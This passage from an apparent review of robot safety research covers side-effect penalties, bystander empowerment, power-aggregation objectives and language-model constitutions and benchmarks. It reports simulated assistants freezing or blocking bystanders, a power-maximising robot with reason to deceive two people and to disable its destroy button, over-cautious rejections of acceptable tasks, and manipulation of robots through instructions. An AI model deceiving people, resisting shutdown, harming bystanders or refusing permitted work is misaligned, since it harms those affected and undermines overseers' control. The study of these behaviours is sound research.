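Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person who doesn't care about the vase has a 50% chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room, while a person who does care has a 1% chance. If the robot starts out undecided about whether she cares, seeing the vase intact after one crossing makes it 66% sure that she does. After five crossings, it is 97% sure. If nobody walks near the vase, it would survive either way, so the robot can't learn from its survival whether she cares.

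Shah and colleagues compared this inference with three alternatives in small grids:

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a moving toy train as well | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harvest apples without being told to | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the train in batteries, as instructed | Yes | Only if small | Only if small | Yes |
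| Keep the train in batteries, not instructed | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from the person's usual path | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot that penalised any change broke the toy train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the battery tests, both penalties counted using up a battery as damage, so the robot changed the batteries only if it had been told to and the penalty was small. The inferring robot concluded that the person wanted the train to run, because one battery was gone and the train was still running. This is an advantage over the penalties, which can only discourage a robot from changing things.

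The inferring robot broke the vase in the last test because the person would never have gone near it. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where she had started, it considered histories in which she might have passed the vase, and so it avoided the vase.

The robot also has to assume how long the person has been acting. It learns little if it assumes too short a time, while too long an assumption still lets it learn what to avoid but makes it misjudge what people want done. For example, if the robot assumes 100 steps, someone who picked two apples doesn't seem to care much about apples. Shah and colleagues also doubt that a robot should act on every task it infers, since it might do an inferred task instead of what the person asked.

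These results rest on strong assumptions. The researchers gave the robot a perfect forward model and a hand-written list of features, and assumed that people choose actions roughly in line with their preferences. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) points out that a room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it. Several people may also have shaped the room, each limited by the others, but the method assumes only one person did. After a few months, the robot's own tidying would also be part of the evidence.

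Lindner and colleagues trained a neural network to find features in their physics simulations, so the features didn't have to be written by hand. They trained other networks to simulate backwards from the present, so the program could sample likely histories instead of considering every possible one. From a single snapshot of a simulated two-legged runner balancing on its front leg, their program learned to balance in a similar way, though it sometimes fell over. But in some running tasks, a much simpler program that just tried to resemble the snapshots did better. The networks that simulated backwards were also hard to train.

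All the experiments from 2018 to 2021 described here took place in grids or physics simulators. They show that a robot can avoid breaking a vase without a rule about vases if it already has a good model of what breaks and what it can undo. Getting such a model of a real home is a large part of the problem.

### Objects that matter for what they mean

Relative reachability would penalize the loss of a child's drawing and the loss of a takeaway menu equally if each made the same number of states unreachable. It could also miss the loss of a keepsake. Suppose the robot breaks a vase that was a present but can get an identical one. If its description of the room doesn't distinguish the two vases, no state has become unreachable.

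Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest weighting each state in the sum and learning the weights from human feedback. That would protect the drawing, but somebody would have to tell the robot about it in some form, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

A robot can sometimes infer what people value from the state of a room, because people often take visible care of things they love. It cannot tell from the room why they care, and the inference is weakest for objects on a high shelf or at the back of a cupboard, where people often put keepsakes. Nobody would have knocked those objects over anyway, so finding them intact is little evidence that anyone took care to protect them.

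Reversible changes are also a problem. If the robot moves the resident's papers from the desk to a drawer, it can move them back, so relative reachability without discounting does not penalize the move. But the robot may never put them back, and the order of the papers may have mattered to her.

### What the robot can reach and what a person can

The penalties in these papers measure what the robot can still do, which may be quite different from what a person can still do. Suppose the robot leaves its laundry basket in the bathroom doorway. The robot can move the basket at any time, so it can still reach every state and the undiscounted penalty is zero. But a resident who uses a wheelchair and can't lift the basket can't use the bathroom until the robot comes back.

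Counting every state that anyone could bring about would not solve this. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) notes that a state can remain accessible entirely because of what others do, while a person's own actions no longer affect whether it comes about. She can still get into the bathroom if the robot moves the basket, but the robot now decides when. To detect that loss, the robot would have to measure her influence, as empowerment does, and do the same for everyone its work affects.

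## When helping one person costs another

Suppose a robot clears the hallway for the resident by stacking boxes outside the bedroom where the visitor is sleeping. The resident can now walk through, but the visitor can't open her door. If the robot maximises only the resident's empowerment, it treats the visitor as part of the surroundings, and the blocked door counts against its goal only if the resident could have gone through it.

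Most experiments on goal-free assistance have involved one assistant and one person, so helping that person could not leave anyone else worse off. Yang and colleagues added a second person. They call the person the assistant serves the *user* and the other person the *bystander*.

### Measuring what a bystander loses

Yang and colleagues compare two assistants in the same surroundings, one that has learned to help the user and a reference assistant that has not. *Bystander disempowerment* is the bystander's effective empowerment with the reference assistant minus her effective empowerment with the trained one:

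D = J(reference) − J(trained)

J is the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode, with later moments counting slightly less. The trained assistant disempowers her if D is greater than zero.

Suppose the visitor would have 2 bits of empowerment at each of three moments with the reference assistant, but 2, then 1, then 0 as the trained assistant stacks its boxes. If all three moments count equally, D is 6 − 3 = 3 bits. The user and the visitor follow the same policies in both cases, so the comparison isolates the assistant's effect better than measuring the visitor's empowerment alone would.

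Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Trade-off actions raise the user's empowerment over the rest of the episode and lower the bystander's by at least some minimum amount. If the trained assistant chooses these actions more often than the reference does, and the bystander's resulting losses exceed whatever she gains from the rest of the assistant's behaviour, she ends up disempowered. For example, 10 extra trade-off actions that each reduce her empowerment by at least 0.5 bits reduce it by at least 5 bits in total, which a gain of 3 bits elsewhere would not offset.

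The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and designers can't use it to predict what a particular robot will do. It does imply that they can't judge the risk from a floor plan alone, because a door that the robot could shut on someone poses little risk if the robot rarely shuts it.

### The experiment with 400 layouts

Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts of walls and movable boxes on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each took the shortest route to a goal, and when either reached one, a new goal appeared elsewhere. In each layout, the researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach a goal. They call the second method goal inference, although this assistant could observe the user's goal, according to an appendix. The baseline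 assistant acted at random.

The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment compared with the reference.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a large difference when the assistant could move any box, but no significant difference when it could move only adjacent ones. More capable assistants were not always worse for bystanders. Among assistants that maximised empowerment, the rate of harm to bystanders fell from 56% to 31% when the assistants could move any box. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants harmed the bystander less often because they had more ways to help the user.

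Most of the percentages are weaker evidence of harm than they seem, because the definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could still leave them slightly worse off than a random assistant would in about half the layouts. With 100 layouts per condition, rates between 43% and 58% are hard to distinguish from that. The 96% rate is clearly higher, while the 31% and 27% rates are clearly lower, which suggests that bystanders usually did at least as well with those two assistants as with a random one.

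The layouts were not entirely neutral either. The program that generated them put boxes around the user and kept the other boxes off the bystander's route to the first goal, so the user started with a lot to gain and the bystander had something to lose.

The program also estimated empowerment more crudely than the definition suggests. It tried each move a person could make next, then had everyone move at random until three steps had passed. It measured how strongly the first move affected where the person ended up. This is a reasonable test of whether boxes are blocking someone in, but it ignores anything the person could achieve with a plan and any loss that takes longer than three steps to appear.

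### Freezing and blocking

The most capable assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. With goal inference, it repeatedly froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the bystander's movements acted as noise that interfered with the user's progress, and that freezing the bystander removed it.

The assistant that maximised empowerment could also freeze the bystander but did so much less. Yang and colleagues think this is because its calculation already assumed that the bystander moved randomly. If so, the difference may be a by-product of how the program estimated empowerment. Salge and Polani found that a robot's own empowerment dropped near an unpredictable person, and a user's empowerment can drop for the same reason. An assistant that correctly predicted that a frozen bystander would stay put might therefore have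 a reason to freeze people.

The researchers also examined layouts in which bystanders lost the most. In one, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. The assistant did this when it maximised empowerment, but not when it used goal inference. In another, an assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way, though it did not learn to do this in every training run.

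In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box from anywhere but left it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the trained one left the bystander no worse off. The choice of baseline matters here as much as it does for side-effect penalties, and people might reasonably disagree about whether a robot that serves one person has to rescue another.

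### Adding the two people's empowerment

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts, systematically varying the positions of goals and keys. The simulated people had to pick up a key before entering a goal.

An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. In those 106, maximising the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander reached goals significantly more often and the user significantly less often than with the assistant that served only the user.

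Leaving out four layouts can't have changed the results much. But the key layouts were unusually bad for bystanders, since the user-only assistant disempowered the bystander in 96% of them, compared with at most 56% of the random ones. The size of the improvement, and of the user's loss, might be quite different elsewhere.

The assistant also needs information about what every bystander can do, which is hard to get in a hospital corridor. Somebody also has to choose how much weight each person's empowerment gets. Yang and colleagues used equal weights but point out that there is no correct answer about whose empowerment should come first. A person who bought a robot may not want it to give every passer-by equal weight.

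A plain sum also ignores how empowerment is distributed. A robot that gives the resident 4 bits and the visitor none gets the same score as one that gives them 2 bits each.

### Giving more weight to people with less power

Heitzig and Potham's measure for groups of people does take the distribution into account. It builds on their measure of individual power, in which C(g) is a person's probability of attaining a possible goal g, reduced for delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that she is certain to reach in three steps has a C(g) of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

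The robot doesn't need to know which goal she has. It works through every goal on a list, predicts how she would behave if she were pursuing it, and combines the results into her individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

The choice between this measure and empowerment affects what a robot does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* compared empowerment, individual power and a third measure, how much a person's path reveals about her goal. In simulations of random one-step situations, the three were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

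To combine everyone's individual power into present aggregate power, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum covers everyone affected, and the parameter ξ sets how much extra weight goes to those with the least power. The proofs hold for any ξ above 0. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the 2025 version of the work, uses ξ = 1.

Suppose two people can each attain 4 goals for certain, so each has 2 bits of individual power. With ξ at 1, the sum is 2⁻² + 2⁻² = 0.5, and P is 1. If one of them can instead attain 16 goals and the other only 1, they have 4 bits and 0 bits. The sum is 2⁻⁴ + 2⁰ = 1.0625, and P is about −0.09. The bits add up to 4 in both cases, but the robot strongly prefers the equal split. With ξ at 0.1, the scores would be −0.80 and −0.81, and the robot would have almost no preference between the two.

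With ξ at 1, the formula also protects a person's last choice between two options, up to a point. If two people have 1 bit of power each, P is 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, P stays below 0 no matter how much power the other gains, so the robot would never make that change.

The protection is weaker in a larger household. With three people at 1 bit each, P is −0.58. If one of them drops to 0 bits while the other two rise to 3 bits each, P increases to −0.32, so the robot would take away one person's last choice to benefit the other two. Heitzig and Potham prove that protecting one person against gains by k others requires a ξ of at least log₂(k + 1), which is 2 for three others and 3 for seven. A higher ξ protects people better but also lets whoever has the least power dominate the robot's decisions.

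The robot then combines the values of P it expects over time, giving extra weight to moments when people have little power, and tends to choose actions that lead to a higher total. Heitzig and Potham don't have it always choose the highest-scoring action, because the measure probably misses something important about power and the robot might pursue the error to an extreme. The drawback is that the robot sometimes takes low-scoring actions. In one of the 2025 examples, it has a small chance of flipping a switch that destroys the world.

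All of this assumes the robot serves everyone equally. For a robot with an owner, Heitzig and Potham suggest using aggregate power as a limit instead. The robot would help its owner in any way that isn't expected to reduce people's aggregate power in the long run. That would suit the laundry robot better. It could put away the resident's laundry without working for the visitor, but it would have to avoid trapping her.

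### What the researchers have shown

Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that maximises long-term human power to behave well in many different ways, but the evidence for this varies greatly.

| Behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Limits the number of options it offers | Proof in a very small model |
| Asks for confirmation before obeying | Proof in a very small model |
| Commits itself in advance to how it will react | Proof in a very small model |
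| Usually keeps its pause button working but disables its destroy button | Approximate analysis and numerical results in a very small model |
| Opens a locked door and gets out of the way | Simulation with one person |
| Follows social norms | Hypothesis, with a worked example that assumes the norm |
| Gives people false expectations of one another | Hypothesis, with a worked example |

Unlike empowerment, the measure can fall when a person is given more options. Suppose each option leads to a different goal, and a person is more likely to pick the wrong one when there are more of them. With one setting for how error-prone she is, she picks the option she wants 88% of the time from two, 60% from six and 28% from twenty. Her power is then 0.63, 1.09 and 0.65 bits, so the robot offers her six. Ordinary empowerment would be 4.32 bits for twenty reliable options and would always rise with more.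 The best number of options depends on the error setting, which has to come from the robot's model of people.

Commitments also matter because people do better when they know what their actions will lead to. Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and a person wants one of them. If the robot labels two buttons and commits to obeying them, she can get either task, which gives her 1 bit of power. If it just does A, she can attain only one of her possible goals and has 0 bits. If it plans to react to the buttons but doesn't label them, she has to guess, and her power falls to −1 bit. Individual power therefore gives a robot a reason to explain how it will react, which transfer empowerment does not.

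The number of times the robot asks for confirmation depends on small details. For a person who chooses wrongly 10% of the time, the robot asks once in the August 2026 paper but twice in the 2025 version, because the 2025 formula doesn't discount the time taken by the first attempt. The results support the claim that the robot will ask, but they don't reliably predict how many times.

The only simulation, also in the 2025 paper, used a small grid in which a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot did not know which cell she wanted to reach and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside. Because she was the only person in the grid, the robot could not reduce anyone else's power by helping her, so the simulation didn't test the part of the method that protects people with less power.

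That part doesn't always lead to an equal split. In the 2025 paper's analysis, a robot dividing a resource between two people shares it equally if each extra unit gives a person as much power as the last, or less. But if power grows with the square of the amount, and the whole resource would give one person 1 bit, half of it would give each person only 0.25. P is then −0.58 if one person gets everything and −0.75 if they share, so the robot gives it all to one of them.

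### Would the robot follow norms?

Heitzig and Potham hypothesize, without a formal analysis, that the robot will follow norms. If most people in the robot's model expect others to keep right, the robot will predict that they keep right themselves, since this helps them avoid collisions and get where they want to go. The robot then keeps right too, because getting in their way would reduce their power.

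The 2025 version works through a similar case with drivers on a street, but assumes the robot already knows that people drive on the right. If the robot instead meets a single driver whom it doesn't expect to have that habit, driving on the left and driving on the right score the same, as long as the robot commits to one. The formula therefore gives the robot a reason to follow a norm only if its model of people already includes that norm. In the corridor example, effective empowerment likewise relied entirely on recordings for the custom of keeping right.

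The argument also covers only norms that help people achieve the goals on the robot's list. The robot would have a reason to knock before entering the bedroom if that list included the visitor's possible goal of not being disturbed, but not if it included only places she might want to go.

The same reasoning can lead to deception. In an example from the 2025 supplement, two people each choose whether to cooperate. In terms of a narrow doorway, cooperating would mean giving way:

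- If both push ahead, each has a 1 in 6 chance of attaining their goal.
- If one gives way, that person has a 1 in 3 chance and the other is certain to succeed.
- If both give way, each has a 3 in 4 chance.

When each person predicts the other correctly, one gives way and the other pushes ahead. With ξ at 1, P is then −3.32. If the robot can make each person believe the other is about to push ahead, both give way and P rises to −1.83, so the robot has a reason to mislead them both.

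Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's aggregate power. That seems too generous, because most people would object to a robot that lied to them about each other, even if it got them through doors faster. They suggest fixing it by penalising the robot for differences between what people believe about one another and what the robot predicts they will do.

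### Human judgement in the model

Heitzig and Potham describe their approach as mostly structural because it depends on what people can bring about rather than on what they want. One objection is that the robot still needs a model of how people behave and a list of goals they might have, and designers have to decide what goes into both. They accept much of this, and identify the parts of their behaviour model that depend on meaning: people's habits, how often people act out of habit, and what people expect of one another.

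Designers may also choose assumptions for reasons other than accuracy. In the 2025 version, the robot assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. That is a legitimate way to design a machine, but it means some of the robot's good behaviour comes from the designers' judgement rather than from the measure of power.

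The list of goals causes a more practical problem, because it may include many more versions of some goals than of others. Suppose the robot can keep open either a person's route to the bathroom or her route to the garden. If the list has one entry for the bathroom and eight for different spots in the garden, the garden is worth 3 bits and the bathroom 0, so the robot blocks the bathroom. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state in the robot's world model as a possible goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But the result then depends on how finely the world model divides the garden. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* also refers to unpublished work on how a robot with this kind of objective can manipulate the choice of its own goals.

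Errors in the robot's model matter more when several people are involved. The formula gives priority to whoever has the least power according to the model, so a mistake about one person changes how the robot treats everyone. If the robot overestimates what a wheelchair user can do, it will give priority to somebody else. It will also give another resident more help than he needs if it underestimates what he can do.

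The formula also counts everyone equally, whatever their reason for being there. Letting in a stranger at the front door would increase his power, and the formula would count nothing against doing so unless the robot predicted what he might do next. Someone has to decide whom to include in the sum and how much weight to give the person with the least power.

The approach survives this objection because designers can make these judgements in advance and other people can inspect them. But the objection weakens the claim that a robot could behave appropriately from structure alone. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of goals from what large language models have learned about people, which they note already includes social norms. A robot built this way would depend on human language even if it never had to interpret a sentence while it worked.

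## Norms learned from human language

A language model can supply a list of human goals in advance, and a robot can also consult it at every step. Training on text and images gives the model information, such as whose cup is on the table or why people knock, that a robot can't get by calculating which states it could reach.

Suppose the laundry robot passes a half-full cup of tea beside an open laptop, and nobody is in the room. A structural heuristic treats the cup as a light object that the robot could move and put back. But the model can predict that the cup belongs to whoever was using the laptop, and that they don't want it in the dishwasher yet, because its training data contained many descriptions of people who left a drink beside their work and came back for it. It can make a similar prediction about the closed bedroom door, since people have written a great deal about being woken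 up or walked in on.

### From a camera image to a decision

A robot that uses a language model first has to connect its camera image with words. One way is to have a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, write a description of the scene. Another is a *joint encoding*, which turns both images and words into lists of numbers. Engineers train the encoder on captioned pictures until a picture and its caption produce similar lists. A common measure of similarity is

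similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u and v are the two lists, and a similarity of 1 means they point in the same direction. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. A photo of a cup gives (0.9, 0.1), the word "cup" gives (0.8, 0.2) and the word "sponge" gives (0.1, 0.9). The photo's similarity is then 0.99 to "cup" and 0.22 to "sponge".

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, used both methods in an early system at Google DeepMind. Their wheeled robots, each with one arm, looked for things to do in four office buildings so that the researchers could collect varied training data. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks. Each attempt followed the same steps:

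1. The robot drives to a place with objects in it, using a map that stores a joint encoding and a position for each object. The map can direct it to a sponge although nobody has labelled one.
2. A vision-language model describes the camera image and lists five objects, such as soap, a napkin and a cloth.
3. A language model uses the description to propose tasks. Its instructions include a robot constitution.
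4. A language model then checks each task against the constitution and the robot's abilities. It either assigns the task to a control method or gives a reason for rejecting it.
5. The program picks one accepted task at random, and the robot attempts it, sometimes with a person steering remotely.

The constitution included adapted versions of Asimov's laws. Its safety rules discouraged the robot from interacting with people or animals and from handling anything sharp, fragile or electrical. Other rules covered the robot's physical limits, such as its maximum load. A laundry robot with this constitution would leave the vase alone, but it would have little guidance on how to act around the resident beyond avoiding her.

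Ahn and colleagues examined 259 proposed tasks and judged 31 of them unsafe or infeasible. The checking step rejected 17 of those 31 but also 28 acceptable tasks, so most of its rejections were mistakes. The people steering the robots refused the 14 unsuitable tasks it missed.

The researchers then set up five harder scenes that included people, sharp objects or lifelike toy animals, and removed the constitution from one or both of the language model's steps.

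| Where the constitution applied | Safe and feasible tasks among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Neither step | 5 of 34 (15%) |
| Checking only | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Proposing only | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| Both steps | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The numbers are small, but the constitution clearly helped at each step. Even when it was used at both steps, one accepted task in six was unsafe or infeasible. Ahn and colleagues accept that a model may not follow its instructions, so they added conventional robot controls and had one person supervise every three to five mobile robots.

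The vision-language model's written description could also be wrong. The language model could not account for a child the description left out, and it might plan around an object that wasn't there. Newer systems often avoid this by giving the image, the rules and the proposed action to a single model.

### Building the ASIMOV benchmark

People wrote AutoRT's constitution by hand. In March 2025, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, which describes how to generate constitutions automatically. To test them, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a particular situation.

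They could not photograph real people in danger, so they altered frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A vision-language model suggested a worrying change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator applied it. The vision-language model then invented several contexts for the new picture, each with good, bad and neutral instructions.

Whether an action is appropriate often depends on the context. A robot may have a good reason to pick up a chainsaw when it is demolishing a wooden structure, but not when it is clearing a dining table.

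For another part of the benchmark, a language model turned brief injury notes from about 100 American hospitals into situations, such as someone slicing carrots on a mandoline and considering whether to use the guard. The researchers also collected pictures by hand for questions that nobody could answer from the text alone. For example, whether the instruction "Place finger under this" is safe depends on what "this" is. The final part contained ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction.

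The evaluation set had 310 situations with 2,273 instructions or possible actions between them, and people supplied 1,140 judgements to compare the models with.

### Writing and amending the rules

The process that altered the pictures also produced rules. The chainsaw picture, for example, led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. The researchers tried several ways of turning thousands of such rules into a constitution. The best method was to consider the rules one at a time, adding each only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.

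They then had a language model amend the rules. The model invented a situation in which a rule gave the wrong answer, rewrote the rule to handle it, and repeated the process with the new version. A robot surgeon that strictly followed Asimov's First Law might refuse to operate because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires it to minimise harm instead.

Sermanet and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model to compare 339 constitutions, measuring how often the model's answers matched people's. In a second test, they told the model to treat good as bad and vice versa, but still follow its constitution strictly. If the model still agreed with people, the wording of the rules was probably responsible.

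| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal agreement | Agreement with values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended 10 times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended 10 times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

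The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two tests. Under normal conditions, the same constitution raised agreement by only 4.1 percentage points over having none. Asimov's laws raised it by 1.5 points, which would be about 17 of the 1,140 judgements if all counted equally. These gains may be too high or too low, because the model without a constitution was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule. Choosing the best of 339 constitutions on the same questions also inflates the winner's score.

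The reversed test separates the constitutions much better. Under normal conditions, even the three-word constitution "Do no harm" achieved 86.3% agreement, because the model can already predict well what people consider harmful and so a short constitution is enough. A long constitution still works fairly well when the model's own judgements are bad, but few residents would read 300,000 characters before using a household robot. The 32 science-fiction rules did almost as well at a twenty-fourth of the length.

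Five rounds of amendments raised one constitution's average from 68.7% to 80.6%, but 10 rounds lowered the score of Asimov's laws in both tests. On the hospital questions, the original laws reduced Gemini's agreement with people from 89.7% to 87.6% but increased that of another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from 90.6% to 92.0%. These differences amount to only two or three answers, because the hospital questions had just 163 human judgements. The best generated constitution on these questions had only six rules and raised Gemini's agreement to 94.7%.

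A constitution is useful even if it raises the score only slightly. People can read it, remove a bad rule, and ask the model which rule led to a refusal. They can also give the same rules to a small model that runs on the robot and may know less about safety.

### From answering questions to controlling robots

ASIMOV tested whether a model could recognise a bad instruction, not whether a robot would avoid carrying one out. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, finds that static tests of language models mostly grade text and rarely cover what happens when a machine acts.

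Google DeepMind has since added videos and questions about the limits of a particular robot in ASIMOV-2.0, introduced in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). In one example, the robot can carry 10 kg with each arm and must use both for anything between 10 and 20 kg. The model must estimate the weight of objects in a picture from their appearance and point out those that meet these conditions. According to *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, the benchmark's website, the developers improved results by training models to reason explicitly about such limits.

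*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, summarises three weaknesses that ASIMOV-2.0 revealed. Models were better at recognising danger in text than in video, no model reasoned adequately about a specific robot's limits, and the smaller models that can run on a robot scored lower than large ones in data centres. A household robot needs to overcome all three weaknesses.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind released another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, for models that direct a robot's movements. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists what it measures:

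- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- stopping the robot when hardware fails or a person gets too close
- holding back tasks that the movement model probably can't do
- asking for help when an instruction or scene is unclear

In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that this model for directing robots outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model stopped a humanoid robot when someone approached and had it resume work once the area was clear. These are the developer's own results, and stopping for a person is much simpler than deciding how to get past one.

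An outside test suggests that leading models are far from reliable. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six general-purpose models control a robot arm. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, contains 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks for a physical arm. Some instructions are dangerous in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others are safe only if the robot chooses a careful route, notices that a cat has jumped into the laundry basket, or remembers that a pan was recently on the heat. The remaining tasks test whether someone can manipulate the robot into doing something dangerous, a risk for any machine that takes instructions in words.

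The models' harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. Zhu and colleagues count potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as well as actual harm. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The highest rate matches 10 in 13, so it presumably comes from the small set of physical tasks. Even the lowest rate, about one in 11, would be unacceptable to people living with a robot.

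In *Inspect Robots* (2026), researchers gave six models four unsafe instructions. Four of the models refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll in most trials. That is a low standard, and the other two, both leading models, did not meet it.

Robots can also be too cautious. Zhu and colleagues found that some models handled scenes smoothly in simulation, but in similar physical tests were so cautious around people that they struggled to work with them. The cause is unclear, but simulations alone could mislead designers about how considerate a robot will be.

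These tests are a poor measure of discrimination. Suppose a resident tells the robot to let in only visitors who look respectable. The robot might turn people away because of their clothes or skin colour, but its harm rate would still be zero because it touched no one. Researchers have tested language models extensively for biased text, but a model that writes politely about a group might still direct a robot to treat its members worse.

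### What remains of the 2017 objections

Roboticists said in 2009 that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a machine because the laws "are in English". Salge and Polani made a similar point in 2017, arguing that robots couldn't turn a directive such as "do no harm" into behaviour. Designers can now paste Asimov's laws into a model's instructions without first translating "harm" into sensor readings, and the model's judgments of proposed actions match people's about 85% of the time.

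Robots have also become better at carrying out spoken or written requests. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that can, when asked, walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in the green bin on the bottom shelf. General-purpose models can do some of this without robotics training. The AI company Anthropic reports that one can sometimes pick a plate off a counter and put it on a stove. Such models still need a separate, already trained movement program to control a humanoid.

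The 2017 claim is therefore out of date, but Park and colleagues found that robots still don't follow verbal directives reliably, especially directives about *how* to do something.

Robots can now also use a model to interpret vague words such as "harm", which weakens the argument from ambiguity, but the model still makes odd mistakes. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues had a model check instructions against a constitution while watching a video call. It correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and rejected the cut when a hand was on the board instead. In another case it rejected cutting the banana because it classed it as fragile. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing.

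Sermanet and colleagues don't regard the egg as a mistake, since some people think it wrong to use animals for food. Improving the model's English would not settle that disagreement. The researchers expect people's preferences to vary by culture and setting, but they did not measure how much. One of their generated rules prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. This rule would make the laundry robot useless, but some healthcare institutions might want it. A high score on ASIMOV shows that a model's answers match the judgements people supplied, but those people may not share the resident's customs.

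Salge and Polani's other objection was that robots perceive the world too differently from people for the two to share a language. Joint encodings partly solve this by giving the word "vase" and an image of a vase similar numbers. However, recognising a vase doesn't tell the robot exactly where it is. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), ten leading models estimated depth with average errors between 0.31 m and 0.95 m. In the earlier example of a robot arm and a person moving towards each other, the arm needed a gap of 0.89 m to stop in time, and even the best model's average error is about a third of that.

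A laser scanner measures distance far more accurately than a system that names objects, but it can't tell a vase from a table leg. A robot that has both still needs to match each name to the right measurements. This is an engineering problem that people can work on without giving up on a common language.

### Turning a judgement into a limit

Because language models are better at recognising a hazard than at measuring it, many designers pair them with a conventional controller. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about the meaning of an action and calls on separate systems to avoid collisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places.

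For example, if a child runs into the hallway, the language model might need only to identify the child, not to estimate a distance or calculate a speed. The controller would then look up a walking speed that engineers have already chosen for children, say 2.5 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s. With the same reaction and braking times as before, the child could cover 1.00 m while the robot stops, and the robot would still travel 0.25 m. The controller would therefore increase the required gap from 0.89 m to 1.25 m.

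If the model misclassifies a child as an adult, the robot will leave too small a gap. A safer design would start with the larger gap meant for children and reduce it only when other evidence confirms that no children are present. Designers could also allow the language model to tighten limits but never loosen them, though overly strict limits might then stop the robot completely.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) supports giving the arithmetic to a controller. The researchers tested language models that direct a humanoid under five safety rules with numerical thresholds. Most models failed to calculate the right intermediate speed when a rule required the robot to slow down. The researchers recommend that ordinary software enforce such limits and any rule with a clear trigger. They left rules that depend more on meaning, such as not handing someone a tool blade first, for later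 work.

Zhu and colleagues' LEASH system addresses this second kind of rule. It is a safety layer for robots that a general-purpose model controls, and it turns a written policy into a number that software can act on. At each check, a fast *decision model* receives the policy, the current camera images and the proposed action, and returns a safety score s between 0 and 1. The software allows the action only if

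s > τ

where τ is a threshold set separately for each type of check. One RoboRisk task asks the robot to put a cup on a coaster, with a laptop in between. With invented scores and a threshold of 0.5 throughout, a run might go as follows:

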